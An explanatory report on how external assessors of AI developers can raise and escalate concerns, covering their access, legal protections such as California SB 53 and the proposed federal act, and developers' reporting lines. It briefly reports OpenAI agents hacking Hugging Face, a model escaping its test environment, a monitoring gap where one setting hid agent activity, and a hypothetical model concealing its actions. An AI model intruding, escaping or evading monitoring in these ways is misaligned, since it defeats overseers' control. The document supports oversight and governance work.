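# Whistleblowing and concern reporting by external assessors of AI companies

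## Who external assessors are and what they can see

An external assessor examines an AI developer's models or safety practices without being its employee. Some assessors test a model before its release, while others read the developer's own account of the risks or work in its offices for weeks. Whistleblowing means reporting wrongdoing or danger to someone who can act on it, outside the usual reporting line. It became an issue for external assessors in 2026, when leading developers began to let outsiders see how they run their most capable models internally. An assessor with this access may learn that a developer knows of a serious risk and is not dealing with it, or that its staff are suffering for having raised it. The assessor has usually promised to keep what they see confidential, and often works for an organisation that needs the developer's goodwill.

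Outside assessment began as a voluntary practice, and many developers still promise it in their safety policies only where they think it appropriate. Legal requirements have begun to go further. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to independent external evaluation, and that an Illinois statute, SB 315, requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

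"Assessor" is a broader term than "auditor". An auditor checks a company's claims against a settled standard, and AI safety mostly lacks one. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the nonprofit behind most of the deep-access work so far, and *Clarifying METR's auditing role* disclaims any intention to present that work as auditing or as meaningful oversight. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Developers do not make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, she argues, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. If she is right, an assessor who believes that a developer is ignoring a danger will often have only their own judgement to cite, whereas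 an accountant could cite a rule.

### Six kinds of assessor

| Kind | Employer | Who pays | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote tester | A specialist organisation, often a nonprofit | Donors or the developer | A model's responses, over the internet |
| Reviewer of a risk report | A specialist organisation, often a nonprofit | Donors or the developer | The developer's written case, often in a fuller version than the public one |
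| Embedded assessor | A nonprofit or a commercial firm | Donors or the developer | Internal systems, staff and documents |
| Commercial firm's assessor | A consultancy, security company or audit firm | The developer, as client | Whatever the contract covers |
| Government institute's assessor | The state | Taxpayers | Usually a model before its release |
| Individually contracted red-teamer | Self-employed, or an unrelated main employer | The developer, by fee | A model or feature, for a set task |

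The kinds overlap. METR has done the first three sorts of work, and a commercial firm can embed its people too.

Most testing is still remote. The assessor sends tasks to a model through an API, an interface that lets one computer send requests to another, and studies the responses. Developers sometimes give assessors access to versions the public never gets, such as unreleased models or variants without the usual refusals. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, includes tests of this sort on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. A remote tester can discover that a model has a dangerous ability but has little chance of learning what the developer's managers did once they knew.

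A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its precautions suffice. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts both with and without the passages it meant to withhold from the public. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it more direct access to non-public information than outsiders had received in earlier exercises. A year after its first review, METR had more material for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. Even so, a reviewer works mainly from what the developer provides and has to take much of it on trust.

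Charnock and colleagues define embedded assessment as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation, typically in its offices. The systems might include the software that monitors the developer's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) and the sandboxes, or sealed environments, meant to contain them. Access to staff might mean interviews, seats in meetings and a login to the internal chat. The documents could include incident logs, records of what agents did, and board minutes. No developer has yet given evaluators all of this access.

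An embedded assessor will come across much of her information without looking for it. She may overhear a conversation about something outside her remit, or an employee may tell her informally about a worry he has never raised with management. Working inside the company also lets the developer observe her. Charnock and colleagues discuss safeguards that include company-managed devices, logs of the assessor's activity and procedures for revoking her access quickly. These are reasonable protections for trade secrets, but they would also let a developer reconstruct which files she opened before she raised a concern.

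Commercial firms have the AI company they assess as a client. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes hiring advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate the company's key findings. The largest such arrangement is Anthropic's with the consultancy Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for the work. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government money and is paying because neither source exists yet.

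Accenture also has other business with Anthropic. It already runs the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in December 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, so it may well meet these criteria. Its assessors would still be in an awkward position if they found something damaging, because reporting it would embarrass one of their employer's business partners. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, found doubts about independence across the field.

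Government institutes are publicly funded, so a developer cannot cut off their funding. In 2024, the US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, and together they covered biological and cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. Where testing is voluntary, a developer can still stop sharing its models with the institutes.

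Developers also hire individuals, such as virologists or security researchers, to attack a model for a few days or weeks and report what they get it to do. This is called red-teaming. Individual red-teamers normally contract with the developer and see little beyond the model and the task. They do not work for an assessing organisation, so they have no colleague or lawyer to consult if the developer dismisses their findings.

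### A relation with three sides

A developer sets its own employees' work, pays them and can dismiss them. For most external assessors, two organisations share those powers. The assessing organisation hires and pays the assessor and agrees terms with the developer. The developer grants access, sets the confidentiality rules and decides whether to invite the assessing organisation back. A developer that dislikes an assessor's report cannot dismiss her, but it can deny her employer access, and her employer can dismiss her.

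An external assessor may also be employed by one organization and work under contract to another. Three people carried out the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra were METR staff, while Ryan Greenblatt was employed by another research group, Redwood Research, and was working under contract to METR on OpenAI's premises.

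METR took no fee for that investigation, in line with its standard policy, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. By August 2026 it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, but it still depends on AI companies for access. METR wrote in a footnote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies. It said its investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. METR stood by its substantive conclusions. The admission is good evidence that the pressure exists, since METR had nothing to gain by making it, and the pressure could work without any threat from OpenAI. It is harder to tell how much the pressure changed the report, because METR could describe only the choices its investigators noticed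 making.

In some older industries, inspectors work for the government and have a legal right to be on site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a banking regulator, keeps a continuous presence inside banks with assets above $500 billion. An assessor embedded at an AI developer is, for now, there only with the developer's permission.

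Every embedded assessor also depends on people inside the developer to explain systems and fetch data. During the OpenAI investigation, METR spoke in some depth with nine of the company's researchers. Employees who help an assessor are as exposed to an annoyed manager as any other employee, so an assessor's concern can have repercussions for someone who never chose to raise one.

### How access widened in 2026

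In March 2026, one METR staff member finished three weeks at Anthropic, with access to some of the systems that monitor and secure the company's own AI agents. Charnock and colleagues consider this the first embedded assessment of a leading developer's internal systems. It was a one-time assessment, and a follow-up was only tentatively planned.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to analyse the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and the parties reached an agreement on 29 July. They planned two days on site. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back for 5 and 6 August and again for 15 and 16 August, making six days in all.

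The investigators saw much more because of the return visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had picked out by searching for signs of intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, along with 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had improvised. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers, and they had to ask OpenAI for data rather than take it directly from the company's infrastructure. The agreement limited them to seven questions about how the agents behaved. It did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation or its plans for repair, which are the subjects on which an outsider would be most likely to find that a company had neglected a known risk.

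*Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in an essay of 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators permanently. They would have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Charnock and colleagues recount that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then also committed to employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft signalled general support. Anthropic announced the arrangement with Accenture six days after the essay appeared.

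On 15 October Anthropic said a METR team had started work with employee-like access. It named SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, and Accenture as further evaluators, and said it was in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the METR team has six members, and *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that they use Anthropic's equipment and workspace. Access was also growing at OpenAI, where one employee from METR and one from Redwood spent three weeks examining the company's internal monitoring. METR published the results a week after Anthropic's announcement.

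Only a few people do this work so far, and each developer sets its own terms. When it announced the Accenture partnership, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. Greater access has not always allowed assessors to disclose more. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR gave its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Assessors now know things about the risks that the public does not know and that they are not allowed to share.

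### An invented example

The following case is invented, though the access that developers now grant could produce something close to it.

Ruth works for a nonprofit that assesses AI developers and takes no payment from them. Under its agreement with one developer, she has a desk in the developer's offices and a company laptop, and she must keep what she learns confidential. While examining the software that monitors the developer's AI agents, she finds a serious weakness that would let an agent do harmful things without anyone noticing. Daniel, an engineer at the developer, explains the system to her and pulls the logs that confirm the weakness. She reports it in writing to the team responsible, which accepts the finding.

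Six weeks later she looks up the entry in the developer's tracking system and finds it marked as fixed. She repeats her test, and the weakness is still there. By then, the developer's staff have begun using a new model that the software is supposed to monitor. When she goes to ask Daniel about it, she learns that his manager has moved him off the project.

Ruth does not know whether somebody closed the entry by mistake, trusted a repair that failed, or wanted the new model in use on time. Nobody has told her why Daniel moved, and he has not asked her to speak up for him. Her employer hopes the developer will renew the agreement next year.

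## What counts as a concern worth reporting

Ruth has noticed a flaw in the monitoring software, a tracking entry that wrongly marks it as fixed, and Daniel's sudden transfer to other work. Any of these might have an innocent explanation. Engineers can repair a flaw, but they are the wrong people to tell if one of them closed the entry knowing the repair had failed. A complaint about Daniel's transfer could hurt him. Ruth has to work out what kind of concern each one is before she can decide whom to tell.

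### Six kinds of concern

Most of what an assessor reports is an ordinary finding, a weakness that the developer missed and is willing to fix. Two of METR's findings at Anthropic were serious but did not call for whistleblowing. During a visit in March 2026, METR's assessor found that the company monitored only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, so changing a single setting hid an agent's activity from monitoring. METR also identified a bug that left some agents' helpers unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than a day, according to Charnock and colleagues.

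In a technical disagreement, the assessor and the developer draw different conclusions from the same evidence. They may disagree about whether a test was hard enough, or how far a result from today's model applies to the next one. A developer that considers the assessor's argument and rejects it has not ignored the assessor. Such disagreements are common in a field with few settled methods, and the usual remedy is to publish both views.

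Disregard of a risk occurs when people who are able to act learn of the risk but fail to respond adequately. It is the hardest of the six concerns to establish, and the next part of this section examines it in detail.

Misleading an evaluator or a regulator is a separate wrong, because it can occur even when the underlying risk is small. In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) give examples an outside evaluator might come across: a company reports only some of its test results, sets up a test that will predictably understate a model's abilities, or misrepresents results to regulators. They wrote the paper for the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies, and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA). If a developer misleads an assessor, she may publish a reassuring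 report that lends her name to the deception.

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) prohibits developers of the most powerful models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban appears to cover a false answer that a developer gives an assessor in private, because it is not limited to published statements.

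A safety framework is a developer's published account of how it will measure and control the most serious risks from its models. SB 53 requires large developers to have one and comply with it, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. A breach of the framework is often the easiest concern to prove, since the assessor can compare the company's conduct with its own text. But a breach is a poor guide to danger, because a company can breach its framework by publishing an update late, or comply with a weak framework while running a serious risk. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, a set of comments on California's plans, warned against protecting reports of danger only where a company has broken its own policy, since this would give companies a reason to keep their policies weak.

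The sixth kind is mistreatment of people connected with the work, including those who raise concerns. It may be unrelated to the safety of a model.

Some developers' whistleblowing policies do not explicitly cover misleading external assessors. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, asked developers which concerns their policies explicitly include. Anthropic and Google DeepMind ticked all five options: breaches of law, breaches of the safety framework, credible safety concerns that break no rule, pressure to suppress concerns, and misleading outsiders such as evaluators. OpenAI ticked every option except misleading outsiders, and xAI ticked only breaches of law.

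### The elements of disregard

A claim that a company disregarded a risk has four parts: someone identified the risk, someone able to act learned of it, time passed, and the response was inadequate. An assessor who can show only three has a different and weaker complaint.

That someone has identified the risk is usually the easiest thing to show. Good evidence is a dated written finding with a test that others can repeat, or an entry in the developer's incident log. The assessor need not have found the risk herself. The case is stronger if the company's staff had already written it up, because the company cannot then blame the finding on an outsider's misunderstanding. A worry that several employees share but nobody has recorded is much weaker evidence.

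The assessor needs a message, a set of minutes or a ticket with a named owner to show that someone able to act knew of the risk. Telling a sympathetic engineer who has no power over the decision does not count. In large companies, the team that caused a problem often does not pass the bad news on. Directors who never heard of a risk have not disregarded it, though whoever kept it from them may have. Charnock and colleagues recommend that each developer make one senior employee formally accountable for reviewing assessors' findings, which would make it easy to prove that someone able to act knew.

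How long a developer can reasonably take to act on a finding depends on the danger. Two months may be reasonable for a flaw in a product still in development, but two days may be too long if agents are already using the system. Some companies have set deadlines. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policy promises an acknowledgement within 7 days, an update within 30 and an outcome within 90, while OpenAI said its policy had no specific timelines. SB 53 requires large developers to give staff who use their anonymous internal channel a monthly update on the investigation. Since none of these deadlines was written for assessors, an assessor handing over a serious finding would do well to propose one. The developer's actions in the meantime are also evidence, especially if it released the model. Assessors on short visits will struggle to judge them, because they may not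 learn whether the developer fixed anything until the next visit, if there is one.

Most of the argument will be about what counts as inadequate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus on how companies should act on the results of external assessments. Charnock and colleagues want serious or unresolved concerns to go to the board, but they don't specify the criteria for sending them there.

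The US securities regulator's conduct rule for lawyers who represent listed companies, SEC (2012), offers a model. A lawyer who finds evidence of a serious violation must report it to the company's chief legal officer, and then to the board or one of its committees unless she reasonably believes she has received an "appropriate response" within a reasonable time. A response is appropriate if it leaves her reasonably believing that there was no violation, or that the company has taken suitable steps to stop and remedy it. It is also appropriate if the company, with the board's consent, has another lawyer review the evidence and then either carries out that lawyer's recommendations or has that lawyer's advice that it has an arguable defence.

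Much of the SEC rule for lawyers carries over to AI. A developer has responded adequately if it gives the assessor good reason to think that the danger is not real, makes a repair that passes her test, or commissions an independent review and acts on it. Evidence of an inadequate response would include a failed retest, a repair aimed at a different problem, or a decision to close the matter without giving a reason. The rule also requires a lawyer who finds the response inadequate to explain why to the people she reported to, which would be good practice for assessors too. The analogy is limited because assessors, unlike lawyers, usually have no statute to measure the company against.

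### Mistreatment

Punishment of staff who raise concerns is the most familiar kind of reportable concern, but an outsider can rarely prove it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising child-safety concerns. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. An assessor working in the building at the time could have recorded what the executive said, to whom, and how soon afterwards she left. The assessor could not have known OpenAI's motive, so a careful report would keep to those facts.

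Developers can also put pressure on assessors. Charnock and colleagues expect evaluators to soften findings if they depend on the developer for future work or grow close to its staff. They also foresee pressure to leave a near miss out of a summary on the grounds that it did no harm. They argue from incentives and do not document a case. The best direct evidence is still METR's admission about its report on OpenAI. A developer may ask an assessor to correct an error, but it acts improperly if it makes something she needs, such as renewed access, depend on what she concludes. Red-teamers are especially exposed because a company can cut off their work by suspending an account.

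Working conditions are worst documented among the people who produce and grade the data that models learn from, whom developers usually hire through other companies. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) follows a writer it calls Katya, who lost her marketing work to AI. She took a job with Mercor, a data supplier whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic. She had to install monitoring software on her computer, and nobody told her whose model she was training. The project stopped two days after she started, and a manager cancelled it a few days later. When Mercor offered her another project, it scheduled the induction for a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she was to sign the contract. She worked that night until she had to sleep. Like most of the workers in the feature, she asked for a pseudonym because she feared retaliation.

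Her account agrees with evidence that researchers and unions have collected elsewhere. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of data workers in the United States, lists low wages, unpaid training, unclear grading and a lack of mental-health protection. Koebler's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (2026) reports on underpaid Kenyans who train models, moderate content and do the work behind sex chatbots, and on the association they have formed to fight for better terms. Through the Data Workers' Inquiry, workers in countries including Venezuela, Syria and Germany have investigated their own workplaces. This evidence shows that abuses occur in several countries and under several employers, but it cannot show how common they are, because much of it comes from campaigners and from workers who chose to speak.

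Few safety assessors would see data workers' conditions, because their agreements direct them to models and monitoring, but one who reads a supplier's contract or examines how a developer obtained its safety data might. The Cairo Review's *AI's Dark Secrets* (2026) argues that multinational companies should answer for data workers' wellbeing. On that view, it would be proper to raise poor conditions with the developer as well as the supplier. There is also a safety reason to raise them, because exhausted workers who fear losing their next task are unlikely to report that the instructions they are following make a model less safe.

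### How sure and how grave

Whistleblower laws set one threshold for a person's grounds for believing that something is wrong and another for how serious the problem must be.

"Reasonable belief" means that the person reporting a concern sincerely believes it and that a sensible person with her knowledge could believe it too. She can be wrong and still have protection. "Good faith" mainly requires sincerity. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains why the difference matters in California. A worker may use the anonymous internal channel in good faith, but the ban on retaliation covers her only if she also had "reasonable cause" for her belief. If her name leaks and she lacked reasonable cause, she has no claim under that part of the law.

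The usual test of seriousness in federal law is a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. California uses almost the same words but ties them to a "catastrophic risk", which it defines with numerical thresholds.

| Law | Grounds required | Gravity required | Dangers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Whistleblower Protection Act (government employees) | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific danger | Any to public health or safety |
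| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | Reasonable belief | Substantial and specific danger, and a failure to respond appropriately | Dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security |
| California SB 53 | Reasonable cause | Specific and substantial danger from a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Expert help with mass-casualty weapons; cyberattacks and serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control |
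| Illinois whistleblower statute | Good-faith belief | Substantial and specific danger | Any to employees, public health or safety |

These entries cover reports of danger. SB 53 and the proposed federal act also protect reports of certain breaches of law. Separately, many assessors do not count as covered persons.

California's threshold is far higher than the others. A foreseeable danger to exactly 50 people does not meet it, and a danger to hundreds might not either if they would die in separate incidents. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the definition excludes a cyberattack of any scale if a human directed the model to carry it out. By contrast, New York's law can cover significant harm to a single person. According to Sayidali and colleagues, courts have not read "substantial and specific" as requiring a catastrophe.

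The federal wording suits an assessor's findings better. An assessor can often say exactly which safeguard fails and which model could exploit it, which makes the danger specific, but she can rarely estimate how many people would die as a result. If legal protection depends on such an estimate, a cautious assessor will probably stay silent.

These tests of danger don't fit mistreatment well. A data worker's unpaid hours pose no danger to the public, so a report about them would have to rely on employment law or on wording like Illinois's, which includes danger to employees.

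### The dispute over "failure to appropriately respond"

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report an "AI violation". The bill defines this as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger. Under this definition, a danger alone is not a violation if the company responds to it appropriately.

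Writing for AIWI and CARMA, Gitau and colleagues support the bill but want those four words removed. They argue that a whistleblower would have to establish both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, which no comparable statute requires. The bill does not define an appropriate response, and the courts could take years to settle what the term means. Until then, an employer could point to any response, even a cosmetic one, and argue that the whistleblower was not protected.

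The best case for keeping the words starts with another part of the bill, which protects a report about conduct that the person "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation. That standard also covers the inadequate response, so she would need to show only that she had sensible grounds for thinking the company responded badly, not that it did. If the company's response was cosmetic, she would still be protected as long as a competent colleague would have recognized that.

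AI developers deliberately look for dangers, and a team that tests whether a model could help someone make a pathogen will sometimes find that it could. A law about failures to respond distinguishes a company that neglects such a result from one that acts on it. The sponsors seem to have wanted this distinction, since *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), from Senator Coons's office, describes the bill as covering "failures to respond to substantial dangers". A blog post from the Institute for Law & AI welcomes the clause because it covers dangers that break no law. Congress could supply the missing definition by adapting the one the SEC already uses for lawyers.

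That is a good answer to the double burden, but the words create another problem. If an engineer discovers a danger and tells her manager the same afternoon, the company has not yet failed to respond, because it has had no time to. Read literally, the bill would not protect her for making that report, even though it gives the company its best chance to act. Removing the words would solve this, and so would protecting reports of a danger as well as reports of a failure to deal with one. The downside would be modest, since the bill protects disclosures only to authorities, to Congress and to people inside the company with power to act. AIWI and CARMA therefore have the stronger argument about the law. An assessor deciding whether to take a finding further should still consider carefully how the developer responded.

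### Four hard cases

Ruth can show the first three elements of disregard. She identified the risk in writing, the team that accepted her finding could make the repair, and six weeks have passed, which is a long time when staff are already using the new model. The fourth element, an inadequate response, is less certain. Her failed retest is evidence of it, but nobody at the developer has seen the result yet, and whoever closed the entry may have believed the repair worked. For now she has an ordinary unresolved finding. She should send the new result in writing, ask who approved the closure, and set a date for a reply. If no reply comes and the model stays in use, she has a case of disregard. If she learns that somebody knew the repair had failed and let her rely on the entry, the developer has misled an assessor, which would be serious even if the flaw proved minor.

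Her grounds would probably satisfy the federal test, because she can name the software, the weakness and the model. It is doubtful that they would satisfy California's test. The state's list includes a model evading its developer's control, but she has no basis for predicting 50 casualties. All she knows about Daniel is that his manager moved him soon after he helped her. She should write down the dates and speak to him before speaking to anyone else.

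In the next case, the assessor has reported that a model sometimes conceals its actions. The developer's safety lead and chief executive read her evidence, discuss it, and decide to use the model internally with extra logging, and the minutes record their reasons. She thinks they are wrong. This is a technical disagreement, and calling it disregard would make the term useless. It would be more than a disagreement if the minutes misstated her evidence, the decision broke the published framework, or the developer never added the extra logging.

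A company can debate a risk honestly and still make a decision that endangers outsiders who had no part in the debate. SB 53 makes no exception for a danger that the company has considered and accepted. Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act as drafted, however, minutes showing that the company debated the danger would be the employer's best evidence.

Some dangers break no law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment, as one did before it reached Hugging Face's systems, and who warned the government. They think it unclear whether current law would protect the employee, because most states protect only reports of illegal conduct. They name New York as the exception, though the Illinois statute that Bullock and Arnold quote also covers dangers. Legality does not affect how such a warning is classified. It is an ordinary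 finding when the assessor first makes it and becomes disregard if the developer does nothing. The assessor should still check the developer's safety framework, because in California a danger that breaks no other law may breach a commitment in the framework that the developer is legally required to keep.

In the last case, an assessor learns of a problem by chance. She is there to examine monitoring, and over lunch an employee tells her that his team has stopped running a biological safety test because it slows releases. He has not told his managers that this worries him. The agreed scope limits what she may investigate, but it does not affect how serious the matter is. Her information is second-hand, and she should not search the company's files to confirm it, since that could breach her agreement and expose him. The proposed federal act protects only "lawful" acts of disclosure, so how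 she obtained the information could matter later.

She also cannot call it disregard yet, because she does not know whether anyone with authority has heard that the tests have stopped. If the framework promises the biological test, though, its absence may already be a breach. Her first step is to ask him whether he will report it himself or let her report it without naming him. Charnock and colleagues concede that it may be hard to set practical limits on what evaluators can blow the whistle on. If the limit excluded everything outside the scope of her assessment, she could report a minor bug in the monitoring software but not the missing biological test.

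## The routes a concern can take

An assessor who has found a serious problem can escalate it to someone with more authority through a route agreed in advance. Her organisation can publish it, within the limits its contract sets. She can also blow the whistle by reporting it outside the assessment's ordinary reporting line.

An assessor who writes to a government body about an unresolved danger is escalating if her assessment agreement names that body as a recipient for such concerns, and whistleblowing if the agreement names nobody. The difference matters because the contract permits escalation, whereas a whistleblower has to rely on whatever protection the law gives her.

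Escalation usually becomes whistleblowing when an assessor keeps pursuing a concern after exhausting the agreed route. This can happen inside the developer, if she calls the company's ethics hotline about the managers she normally reports to. It can also happen when her own employer accepts the developer's answer and she does not, in which case she takes any further step alone.

Publication becomes whistleblowing when it includes something the developer was entitled to remove. Charnock and colleagues point out that, in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the engagement's scope and terms. An investigator who published a redacted passage would have made an unauthorised disclosure, even if the passage was harmless. Publication within the agreed limits can still put pressure on a developer. Charnock and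 colleagues want evaluators to publish at least every quarter and to list the recommendations that the developer has not yet addressed. Quarterly publication would suit problems that take a long time to fix, but it is slow for a danger that already exists.

### Four ways to arrange escalation

The simplest arrangement is to have no procedure. The assessor reports to the team she is assessing, which can fix problems within its own job but cannot compel anyone else to act. METR's assessment at Anthropic in March 2026 seems to have worked this way. Charnock and colleagues found no formal process in METR's public report for what would have happened if Anthropic had refused to act on a finding. This arrangement is easy for developers to accept because it commits them to nothing. It fails when the team disagrees, is too busy or has something to hide, because the assessor has nobody else to tell.

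A developer can instead name one senior employee who must review the findings and oversee the response. Anthropic already has a suitable post, the Responsible Scaling Officer. Someone at this level can usually make a team respond and find engineers to do the work. It also takes the concern out of the hands of the people who caused it. But the officer works for the company and may want to play down an awkward finding. The officer may also lack the standing to make the chief executive or the board accept an expensive remedy, such as withdrawing a model. In the worst case, the officer approved the decision the assessor is complaining about.

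An independent oversight body can, at least in principle, overrule management. Charnock and colleagues give as examples the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. OpenAI announced in 2024 that its committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The trust's main power is to elect directors, so it can change who governs Anthropic but is poorly suited to getting a bug fixed quickly. Such bodies fail when their members are too close to management or when they have no power to order a remedy. If the safety officer decides which concerns are serious enough to send up, the board hears only what the officer chooses to pass on, so assessors need the right to write to the board directly.

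Under the most demanding arrangement, the evaluator sends a government body a largely unredacted report written for that body. The agreement would specify in advance which body receives the report, what must still be redacted, and how serious a concern must be to be reported this way. Charnock and colleagues suggest limiting this route to cases such as potential breaches of law and imminent threats to safety. A government may be able to investigate and order a fix even if the developer disputes the finding. The route fails if the chosen body lacks the powers or staff to act. It can also fail before any assessment starts, because a developer that fears being reported to the government may decline to invite assessors.

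Charnock and colleagues recommend that developers adopt the routes to the senior officer and the oversight body now, and add escalation to government as the practice matures. That order is realistic while assessors depend on developers to invite them, but it leaves one grave case uncovered, in which the board knows of a danger and does nothing. For that case, Charnock and colleagues rely on whistleblowing. They ask that individual evaluators be free to take reasonably held concerns to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own organisation.

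### Developers' own whistleblowing lines

Most large developers run a reporting line for staff, and OpenAI's is the most clearly open to outsiders. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to employees, the extended workforce and "anyone else providing services to OpenAI". That includes paid red-teamers, but it less clearly includes a nonprofit that investigates without a fee, which might deny that it is providing a service to the company. OpenAI's *Supplier Code of Conduct* (2026), updated on 15 October, removes most of the doubt. It says people can report concerns about OpenAI or OpenAI-related work through the company's Integrity Line, anonymously if they wish. It also prohibits suppliers, including partners, from discouraging anyone from reporting to OpenAI or to a government.

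Under the policy, members of the extended workforce should go to their own employer first, unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. A complaint that OpenAI's managers are ignoring a risk involves its employees, so an assessor could take it straight to the line.

The route a report takes depends on how OpenAI's compliance team classifies it. The team aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30 days, and it can open an investigation. For an "AI safety concern", the team instead asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not regard this as a formal investigation and sets no deadline for it. But an intentional breach of the company's safety policies counts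 as misconduct, so an assessor with evidence of one should say so plainly and not describe it only as a safety concern.

The whistleblower-support group AIWI judged OpenAI's policy for raising concerns the most comprehensive that any leading AI company had published (*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy*, 2026). It found that OpenAI had wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. It also found no way to appeal an outcome, and could not tell how independent the compliance team is of the company's lawyers and executives. Two months earlier, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had each told the Future of Life Institute that their whistleblowing functions could investigate senior managers without anyone's approval. Outsiders have little way to check these self-reported answers.

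Anthropic's position is less clear. In the same survey, it said that its whistleblowing policy protects research collaborators and suppliers with access to its systems, which would cover many assessors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) recorded that Anthropic had not made the policy public. According to AIWI, by January 2026 Anthropic had published a whistleblowing policy on breaches of its safety framework. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists other routes expressly for third parties: a form for security vulnerabilities, paid rewards for finding flaws, and an email address for safety issues. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* asks researchers to coordinate with the company on when they publish a vulnerability. These routes suit reports of technical flaws but are poorly suited to complaints that managers knew about a flaw and did not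 act.

Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that it protects suppliers with access to its systems, although contractors have fewer reporting channels than employees. If Google DeepMind misses its own deadlines, a person who reported a concern may take the concern to its leadership and to outside parties. That is a better promise than OpenAI's, but in January 2026 AIWI counted Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the companies that had not yet published their whistleblowing policies.

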